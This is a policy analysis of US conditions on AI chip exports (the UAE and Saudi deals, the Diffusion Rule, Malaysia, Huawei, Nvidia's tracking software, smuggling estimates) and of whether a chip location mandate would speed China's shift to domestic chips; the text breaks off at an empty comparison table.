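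Microsoft then agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42, which would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in what Microsoft called a binding agreement. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, the Biden administration's terms included cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. Microsoft later reported that its licences from that administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE. That equals only about 6,800 H100s in peak arithmetic speed.

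G42 replaced a supplier, sold investments and let an American company run much of its computing in exchange for a fairly small number of chips. But the conditions applied only to G42, not to the whole UAE. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still operated in the UAE a year later, and that smugglers had sent AI chips to China through the country.

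### The 2025 deals in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to Particle.news' *Trump Finalizes AI Export Deals with Gulf States*. That many chips would cost $20 billion at about $40,000 each. Reuters reported that a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to Washington's, with strong protections against diversion.

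Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, ordered 18,000 chips as the first instalment of a plan for several hundred thousand over five years. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, reportedly promised that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment.

Deliveries took much longer than the announcements suggested. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* had warned that opponents in Washington might delay licences or add monitoring conditions. The first licence for the UAE deal came that autumn and covered only data centres run by American companies, with nothing for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

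On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. The department said both must meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but did not publish the details. MEI's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the sale modest. G42's allotment was about a third of its annual share under the May agreement.

| | Chips | Who would operate them | Main conditions |
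|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | About 6,800 H100-equivalents under Biden-era licences | Microsoft | G42 removes Chinese equipment and gives security assurances |
| UAE agreement, May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year | Mostly American companies | The UAE tightens its rules against diversion |
| Humain's first order, May 2025 | 18,000 | Humain | US export licence |
| Approvals of November 2025 | Up to 35,000 each | G42 and Humain | Security and reporting requirements |
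| UAE rule, July 2026 | No fixed limit | Approved companies and the UAE government | G42 becomes a US company by April 2027 |

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026 Washington went much further with BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which lets approved buyers in the country import AI chips without a licence. Approved buyers include Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and several American technology firms, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026). Other companies in the UAE can apply for approval. BIS also plans to look favourably on licence applications from the Emirati investment company MGX, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

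G42 and Core42 will lose this access if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. For a company at the centre of the UAE's AI plans, selling a majority stake to foreigners is a much bigger concession than installing a tracking program. The sale would also give Washington more oversight of G42's operations.

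Washington otherwise asked for little. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's commitments to protect American technology. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found no sign of new security commitments. They point out that G42 can now buy chips without the conditions Commerce had put on earlier shipments, and that limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres disappeared because they were part of the old licences.

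That gap lasted four months. On 19 November BIS began to require a licence for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The UAE's exemption doesn't appear to remove this licence requirement. Egan and colleagues explain that the exemption does not override the section of the export regulations on end uses, which is where BIS put the new control.

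Saudi Arabia has no such exemption, so its buyers still need licences. Leber and colleagues expect it to ask for the same treatment. The UAE probably got better terms in large part for reasons other than chip security. According to Freifeld, BIS cited Emirati help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Few other countries can offer as much.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

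The Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before it left office. The rule never took effect, but it was the closest thing to a general condition on AI chips for most of the world. It would have let 18 close allies buy almost freely, kept shutting out China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, and capped purchases by everyone else.

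The cap for each country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count toward it. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls with Washington's, and a company that met American security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years.

Governments objected to the group they were placed in at least as much as to the size of the chip caps. The rule put ten European Union members in the top group and the other 17, including Poland, in the capped group. The European Commission said that Europe was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Switzerland was also capped. Its largest supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia chips about as powerful as the H100, and the cap allowed more than four machines of that size. Few Swiss buyers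 would have reached the cap by 2027, but a country planning a large AI industry could not be sure that Washington would raise it in time.

The Indian government's AI programme would also have fitted under the cap. The programme, called the IndiaAI Mission, had assembled some 38,000 processors for researchers and start-ups by late 2025. India's private companies were planning much larger data centres, which might have exceeded the cap.

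American suppliers were angrier. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that capped countries would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. Both companies stood to lose sales. The Trump administration made the same argument on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS also complained that the rule downgraded dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. It formally scrapped most of the rule in November 2026.

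The Diffusion Rule is therefore evidence of what governments will complain about, but not of what they will do, because none of the capped countries had time to show whether it would have bought Huawei chips instead.

### Malaysia and Indonesia under the new licence rule

Malaysia is a better test because a restriction now applies to it. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have an unusually high risk of diversion. India, Poland and Switzerland are not on the list. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed, and countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or blacklisting (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in the Malaysian state of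 Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one.

Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Within two days of the announcement, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the government planned to inform all 117 approved projects once it had the details. But Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips, and Johari wanted names and shipping documents before accusing anyone of smuggling.

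Most public complaints have been about uncertainty and delay. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for clearer guidance and more support for companies applying for licences. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, rejected American claims that the city had excess capacity.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has tried to accept American conditions for American companies without applying them to others. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia would let Washington decide where American companies could export chips they made in Malaysia, but would not stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Anwar said he did not expect the American terms to become a problem, "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance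 its chip and electronics industries.

Five days later Anwar said that talks with Washington were continuing and sent two ministers to ask chipmakers about the effects of the US restrictions, since tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he also hoped for a common position among Southeast Asian countries, which would give them more bargaining power than Malaysia has alone. None of this amounts to customers leaving for other suppliers.

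In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to serve a Chinese AI company, INF Tech, the kind of arrangement Washington is trying to stop. It appeared to be legal at the time. Even if each chip counted as only one H100, the cluster would be three times the size that now triggers the licence requirement. Indosat could lose a customer under the new rule, which would hurt it much more than having to prove where its chips are.

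### Huawei's attempts to sell abroad

Huawei has tried several times to become the alternative supplier for buyers who dislike American terms. Its best-known attempt was in Malaysia, where a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced on 19 May 2025 that the country would be the first outside China to run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 units installed by 2026. It was unclear whether a unit was a chip or a whole server.

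Teo's office withdrew the remarks on Huawei about a day after the announcement, and the trade ministry described the project as a private venture by a local company, Skyvast. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already cited the announcement as proof that Washington had scrapped the Diffusion Rule just in time.

Washington had also made it riskier to buy from Huawei. On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. BIS soon removed the phrase from its announcement but kept the guidance. China's commerce ministry threatened legal action against anyone who enforced it. A Malaysian company considering Ascend chips could face legal action from Washington for buying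 them, or from Beijing for refusing them on Washington's instructions.

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It was offering only a few thousand of its older 910B chips, along with remote access to more powerful systems in China. Huawei had not completed any deals, and the Emiratis had shown little interest. Even 5,000 chips would have been only 1 per cent of the number the UAE could buy from Nvidia each year.

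American pressure may have deterred some foreign buyers, but Huawei had few chips to sell them anyway, and it shelved its wider overseas launch in 2026. This makes it hard to tell how many would have switched if Huawei could have supplied them.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it "will require" neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its location and monitoring software. Customers would use the software to support BIS audits, and Nvidia will keep inspecting some sites in person. This is the first tracking condition to apply to a broad class of foreign buyers rather than to a single company or deal.

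Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. This requirement is a promising test of whether customers will accept tracking, but it has barely begun, and Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date. A company that refused would lose the benefits of partnership, which may be a milder penalty than losing its chips.

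The trade's early reaction was grudging but not hostile. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new American rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, and that Washington risked "vilifying an entire region". But the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval.

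Rudometkin sells Nvidia's products and so has a reason to be agreeable. A neocloud that must run the software on its own machines may see it differently. Still, the reply is consistent with the idea that a location check is most valuable to buyers who need a licence, as Malaysian buyers have needed since November.

The licence rule also makes the test harder to interpret, because it took effect less than two weeks before Nvidia's announcement and affects many of the same companies. If a Thai neocloud orders fewer chips in 2027, the cause could be the tracking software, the wait for a licence or the loss of Chinese tenants. Neoclouds in countries outside the licence rule, such as India or Norway, will provide clearer evidence of tracking's effect. If they install the software and keep ordering, tracking alone has probably not deterred them.

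Governments have so far given Fleet Intelligence little attention. Anwar's remarks the following week were about American export rules, which matter far more to Malaysia than one company's software. Beijing, by contrast, summoned Nvidia in 2025 over a tracking requirement that did not yet exist.

The requirement also leaves out large groups of buyers. It does not cover American cloud companies abroad, and Nvidia's announcement mentions only neoclouds, not universities, government laboratories or ordinary businesses. If G42 becomes an American company by April, the requirement presumably won't apply to it either.

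### Why buyers accepted, and how they are hedging

Most of the evidence suggests that buyers accepted American conditions because nobody else could supply equivalent chips. Xiao described G42's break with China as a choice it was forced to make, and Anwar spoke of having no alternative, but neither mentioned trust in Washington. Supply figures also support this explanation. A GB300 does more than twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so the 500,000 chips a year promised to the UAE would exceed 1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2026.

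Trust may still have played some part. Turning G42 into an American company would be very hard to undo, and the UAE would be unwise to agree to it if it expected Washington to abuse its position. A government can take that risk because it trusts the United States in general, or because it thinks its investments and military help give it enough influence to get fair treatment, so the concession doesn't show that Emirati officials would trust a particular piece of tracking software.

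Several buyers that accept the terms for lack of an alternative are looking for one. Those in the Gulf are looking mainly to Europe. Leber and colleagues point to MGX's larger commitment to a data centre near Paris with the French AI company Mistral, and to the Saudi oil company Aramco's investment in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers. They interpret both as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. An opinion article from PubAffairs Bruxelles likewise describes European firms as a way for Gulf monarchies to diversify.

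These investments do little to reduce dependence on American chips. Nvidia is a partner in the Paris project, and Pasqal's machines cannot replace AI chips for training models. A Gulf investor with computing power in France is less exposed to changes in American policy towards the Gulf, but the French and Gulf sites both still need Nvidia's chips.

Europe's plans will probably also rely on American chips. The European Commission wants up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, so that European companies don't have to rent from American clouds. A single gigafactory in Poland would have needed twice the country's basic allowance under the Diffusion Rule. No European company makes a comparable AI chip in quantity, so most of the processors will probably come from Nvidia or AMD. The EU is also funding European processor designs, but these are years from replacing American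 chips in large training clusters.

India is trying to develop its own AI chip, and the IndiaAI Mission has spread its purchases across several American designers, including AMD and Intel. This protects against a shortage or price rise at Nvidia but not against an American law, which would apply to all of these companies.

Gulf states and other third countries have so far hedged mostly against American cloud companies and American politics, and they still rely on chips that a US tracking rule would cover. Chinese systems would be the real hedge, but there are few signs of them outside China. Governments are still paying for their own data centres and engineers, which would make it easier to switch if Huawei or anyone else had enough good chips to export.

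## How much a chip security mandate adds to the effect of export controls

Foreign buyers of American AI chips already deal with export licences and checks on their owners and customers, and buyers in China also need their own government's approval. A location requirement speeds up indigenization only if it changes what buyers do beyond all that. Its marginal effect is the difference between two possible futures:

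marginal effect = domestic chip output with export controls and a mandate − domestic chip output with export controls alone

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a country makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year today. In 2029 it would make 3 million under export controls alone, or 3.1 million under export controls and a chip security mandate. With both policies, annual output would grow by 2.1 million, but the mandate would account for only 0.1 million of that growth.

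A mandate could affect demand for domestic chips in four ways. Lawful Chinese customers could lose trust in American chips, smugglers could find it harder to supply China, and buyers in third countries could switch to other suppliers. All three would increase demand for non-American chips. A mandate could also reduce that demand if Washington approved more exports because it could check where the chips went.

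### What buyers face without a mandate

The baseline has become much stricter in 2026. Fusion Worldwide's *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers* reports that by mid-July Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers authorised to buy its advanced chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia also wants neoclouds to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips, and that it can take chips back if a data centre runs late. Foreign data centres that already sell more computing power to Chinese companies than the November rule allows have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

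Nvidia's plan to require non-American neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence overlaps most with a mandate. For a Thai neocloud that installs the tool, a law requiring a location check would change little. The law would mainly extend the requirement to buyers outside Nvidia's plan, such as universities and ordinary businesses, and to customers of other American chipmakers such as AMD. It would also stop Nvidia from dropping the requirement if sales slowed.

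A legal requirement to verify chip location could still reduce buyers' trust more than the same check offered by a supplier. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would suggest deepening American control over AI technology. That is plausible, but Nvidia's tool already serves BIS audits, so a buyer who fears the US government has reason to worry about the tool even without a law.

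If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act in the same package, the baseline for measuring the mandate's added effect should include their effects too. The Overwatch Act would further shrink the lawful Chinese market, leaving fewer customers who might stop buying because of a location requirement.

### Few lawful Chinese sales are left to lose

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China in November 2026. Those shipments were the main lawful trade that a location requirement would cover, and distrust of a new American law cannot reduce them while they are stopped.

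The trade could restart, however, and it could be large. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the January rule on the H200 could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this would equal roughly one million H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But in the summer Beijing was reportedly willing to let in fewer than 200,000 H200s, which is probably a better guide to what a mandate could put at risk.

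BIS made H200 licences conditional on recipients screening their own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). That condition is more intrusive than a location check, yet Chinese companies still applied. A company that accepts US rules about its customers is unlikely to refuse a chip because its location is known.

Beijing's reaction matters more than the companies'. Chinese officials could cite American tracking as a reason to refuse imports, as in the H20 case. But they were already holding back most H200s without a tracking law, so the law would probably change the reason they give more often than it would change whether they let the chips in.

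### How many chips smugglers bring in

Smugglers currently supply China with far more computing capacity than the licensed trade does. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled capacity totalled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000, three times the figure for 2024, partly because smugglers had moved to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

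Epoch AI began with indictments and news investigations, which together allege the diversion or disappearance of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and much smuggling never comes to light. In simplified form:

chips smuggled = chips in known allegations × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

If half of the 300,000 arrived and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is 300,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million if only a tenth is detected, and about 190,000 if four fifths is. Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess of about 25 per cent draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is much of the reason the interval is so wide.

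It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by how many chips each one sells. Reselling these chips is legal within China, so journalists could find dealers and ask about their business. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is encouraging, although some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence.

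Older estimates were lower, mainly because they covered periods that ended earlier or assumed older chips. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. Epoch AI's figure for that year, 169,000 chips, is well within that range.

Trade records suggest that the flow is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' customs statistics often differ for innocent reasons, though rarely by a factor of six. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced individual shipments and found only 50, worth about $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities.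 It counted only chips named in the documents, so these are examples rather than an estimate of the total.

### The Super Micro case

The largest known case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

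1. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers, supposedly for its own use.
2. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to that company.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.
4. False documents told Super Micro's compliance staff that the Southeast Asian company was the final user.

The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of the total in its database of allegations.

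To pass inspections, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of them for a Commerce Department visit. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers so they could transfer the stickers.

Sun pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

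A signal-based location check would have been much harder to fool than those inspections, because a dummy server contains no working chip and so cannot sign a challenge with the real chip's secret key. But the Chip Security Act would also allow on-site audits, and the same trick could fool an auditor who only reads serial numbers. Rehman (2026) adds in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which could give an operator time to prepare.

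### What less smuggling would do

If a mandate stopped half the flow at the 2025 rate, China would lose about 240,000 H100-equivalents a year. To replace them, Huawei would have to raise its 2026 output by more than a quarter, which it could not do quickly because memory is so scarce. In the short term, China would have less computing capacity and higher prices for what remained, much as if Washington had tightened export controls.

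The money spent on smuggled chips could matter more over time. In Epoch AI's data, the two biggest cases, Super Micro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, involve about $4.2 billion of hardware and 252,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $17,000 each. At that price, 240,000 H100-equivalents would cost $4 billion. Chinese buyers often pay smugglers one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so if they could no longer buy smuggled chips, they would have $6 billion to $8 billion to spend with other suppliers. Bernstein values China's entire AI chip supply in 2026 at $19 billion, so even part of that spending would add substantially to orders for Huawei and its rivals.

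This result is awkward for both sides of the debate, because the mandate would push buyers towards Chinese chips most strongly if it stopped smuggling. If it failed to do so, it would have little effect through this channel.

The law alone probably won't halve the flow. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator and supports the bill, calls the location check "an investigative tool" in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026). Someone would still have to follow up its leads, and CSIS argues that BIS lacks the staff and tools. If it works, Nvidia's own tracking plan would also catch some diversions before the mandated check does, because it targets neoclouds such as Megaspeed.

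### When a buyer would leave

A buyer in a third country who can get American chips legally has a simpler decision. If *M* is what the monitoring seems to cost the buyer per chip, and *A* is the American chip's advantage over the best available alternative, then the buyer leaves if

M > A

where A = cost of doing the same work on the alternative − price of the American chip

Both sides are in dollars. *M* includes any real expense plus a dollar value for the buyer's fear of spying, a shutdown or new conditions later.

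Epoch AI's figures give a rough value for *A*. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) of very low-precision arithmetic and costs about $40,000. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do 2 petaflops, and Epoch AI assumes it costs $20,000. Matching one B300 takes 6.75 Ascends (13.5 ÷ 2), which would cost $135,000. The B300's advantage is therefore $95,000, so a buyer would switch to Ascends only if being monitored seemed worse than losing that amount, which is more than twice the B300's price.

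The gap in performance per dollar disappears for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The B300 reads 8 terabytes per second and the Ascend 950DT reads 4, so two Ascends match one B300 for the same $40,000. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can generate answers, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. Even a slight dislike of monitoring could therefore lead a company that mainly runs models to choose Ascends.

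That tie depends heavily on the assumed price. Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for the 950DT by late 2026, which changes the result considerably:

| What the buyer needs | Ascends to match one B300 | B300's advantage if an Ascend costs $20,000 | B300's advantage if an Ascend costs $37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6.75 | $95,000 | About $210,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | Nothing | $34,000 |

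Software widens the gap further. If Huawei's less mature software let its chips reach only two thirds of the efficiency of Nvidia's (an invented figure), a buyer would need 50% more of them. At $20,000 per Huawei chip, that would raise the B300's advantage to about $162,000 on arithmetic and $20,000 on bandwidth. A buyer with existing CUDA programs would also have to pay to convert them. If that cost $50 million and the buyer wanted the equivalent of 10,000 B300s, the conversion would add $5,000 per B300 to the advantage.

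The cost of power matters less. A B300 is rated at about 1.4 kilowatts, so running it for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs roughly $5,000. If each Ascend used half as much power (another invented figure), the 6.75 needed to match one B300's arithmetic throughput would use about $17,000 of electricity. The $12,000 difference is small compared with the price of the chips, though an operator with a limited grid connection might care more about the amount of power used than about the bill.

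These calculations matter only if a buyer abroad can get Huawei's Ascend chips in quantity. The 950DT, the Ascend chip that ties on bandwidth, is also the one that uses scarce high-bandwidth memory. Switching to AMD wouldn't avoid the mandate, because the law would also cover AMD's advanced chips.

### How large the fear would have to be

A location check would add little to the cost of a chip. CSIS cites an estimate of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of landmark servers. Spread over the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, that is less than $3 per chip. If only a third of those chips were exported and the cost were spread over them alone, it would still be under $7 per chip. Management and audits would add to this, but almost all of *M* would have to come from fear.

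Suppose a buyer's only worry is that Washington will disable the chip, leaving the buyer to replace it with Ascends at a cost of *R*. Let *p* be the probability the buyer assigns to this. The American chip is the worse bet if

$40,000 + p × R > R

With *R* at $135,000, *p* has to exceed 70 per cent. For bandwidth at Huawei's quoted price, *R* is $74,000 and *p* has to exceed 46 per cent. At the assumed price of $20,000 per Ascend, any risk would be enough. The losses from a shutdown during a crisis would also far exceed the price of replacement hardware, so a ministry or a bank might switch at a much lower probability.

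But buyers also held some of these fears before anyone proposed a mandate. If the law raises the perceived cost of monitoring from *M* to *M* + *m*, it drives away only those buyers for whom

M < A < M + m

The law drives away only the buyers whose advantage from using American chips is between *M* and *M* + *m*. Buyers below that range had already left American chips or never bought them, and buyers above it stay. Probably very few buyers who train large models are in the range, because the American advantage is so large for that work. More of the buyers in the range run finished models and could use Chinese chips, and their number would grow if Huawei cut its prices or began exporting in volume.

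So far, third countries have accepted conditions much stricter than a location check. Demand for Nvidia's chips also exceeds supply, so if one buyer switched to Huawei, Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else. Huawei is equally short of chips and would have to fill the new order with chips that would otherwise go to a customer in China. Until Chinese supply grows, such switches would mostly change who owns the chips and add few new ones.

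### Sales that a check could make possible

A location check that drives away some customers could also bring in others. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of an AI safety group, argues that BIS must currently choose between broad restrictions, which hinder smuggling but send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and generous approvals, which let smugglers take more chips. If BIS could verify where chips were, it could approve more sales without losing track of the chips.

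Companies that sell location technology make the same case. Three of them, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, were among the signers of a letter to Congress in June 2026. NBC News' *Chips Security Act gains industry support* quotes GeoComply's chief executive, Kip Levin, as saying that verification would give policymakers confidence to approve "larger deals and broader exports", and notes that the signers would probably benefit from the requirement. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026), the bill's sponsors told the commerce secretary that they expect it to "open new markets".

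The argument is reasonable, but it depends on Commerce choosing to allow more chip sales, which the bill would not require. Officials might add the check to the existing conditions instead. Washington also doesn't always wait for better verification before relaxing its rules. The UAE got its licence-free treatment in July without a new location requirement, largely for diplomatic and commercial reasons.

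A location check also gives BIS only part of the information it now wants. According to Fusion Worldwide, guidance from May 2026 shifted attention from where chips end up to who owns the buyer. A Malaysian company with hidden Chinese owners could pass every location check. A check might help the Asian buyers whom Nvidia has cut off prove that a data centre exists and contains the chips, but they would still need to document their ownership.

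The extra sales are most likely when the main doubt is where the chips will end up, as with a locally owned Malaysian cloud company that has no Chinese customers. Even then, no government has promised to grant a licence in return for a location check.

### The arguments about lost trust

CSIS makes the fullest case that American firms would lose customers because of the mandate. Besides the Clipper chip, it cites the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly over fears that Washington controls the jet through its software. CSIS also expects Beijing to use even a limited tracking rule as evidence of American overreach.

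The F-35 shows that close partners can object to American control. But a country that rejects the F-35 can buy a European fighter, such as the Eurofighter or the Rafale, while Nvidia's best chips have no such substitute. CSIS also lists the F-35's rising cost among the reasons for reconsidering the purchase. The prediction about Beijing is easier to believe because it fits the H20 case.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's lobby, agrees with CSIS about trust. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms and says rushing them into law risks undermining global trust in American chips. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement the measures. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's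 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act 9.5.25* (2025), the association had also warned that a quite different bill, which would give American buyers priority for scarce chips, could send foreign customers to competitors by making American supply seem unreliable. That risk is arguably greater than the risk from a location check, since buyers without priority may get no chips at all. An industry group has good reason to warn of lost sales whatever the bill, so its warnings are weak evidence about the effect of location checks in particular.

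The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, argues on more technical grounds that security mechanisms would need extra components, power and processing, and could introduce weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Buyers might then turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. However, the group was responding to the original 2025 bill, and a software check on existing chips needs no new components. Its warning about hackers is harder to dismiss, because a published flaw that let an attacker disable chips through the location software would raise *M* for every customer at once.

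The Action Fund argues that location checks would increase sales of American chips by keeping countries from choosing inferior Chinese ones, but its own figure for Huawei's output weakens this argument. It says that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, which is well below current estimates. If Huawei has so few chips to sell, those countries have little choice but to buy American ones, with or without the checks. In the short run, the shortage of Chinese chips makes it less likely that a mandate will either drive away many buyers or keep many from switching to Huawei.

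CSIS proposes voluntary verification instead, with easier access to chips for companies that take part. Buyers who want to prove their good faith would keep much of the benefit, and nobody else would have to accept monitoring. A voluntary scheme would do less than a mandate to stop smuggling, because a front company could decline to join and buy through ordinary channels.

### Effects before the bill passes

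Buyers and suppliers can react to a bill long before it becomes law. Nvidia says in its financial filings that draft bills have already hurt its business in China. A Chinese chipmaker might invest because it expects the law to bring new customers, and a foreign buyer might delay a large order until the rules are clear.

Nvidia may have reacted to the bill too. It announced its tracking requirement three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify to the Senate, and in March the sponsors had asked Commerce to start on some of the bill's provisions without waiting for Congress. If pressure from the bill led to Nvidia's requirement, sales just before the law would already reflect part of the mandate's effect, and comparing them with sales just after it would understate that effect.

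Early orders could distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose a company plans to buy 10,000 chips in 2027 and 10,000 in 2028, when the requirement would be in force. If it instead buys 15,000 in 2027 to avoid the requirement and 5,000 in 2028, sales fall by two thirds in a year, although the seller has lost no orders overall.

### The channels compared

A mandate would probably do little to speed China's shift to domestic AI hardware over the next two or three years. Lawful sales to China have almost stopped and third-country buyers have few alternatives, so any noticeable effect would most likely come through smuggling. Only smuggling's volume has been measured, so most estimates of the effects' size are rough judgements.

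| Channel | Effect on the shift to domestic chips | Likely size | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
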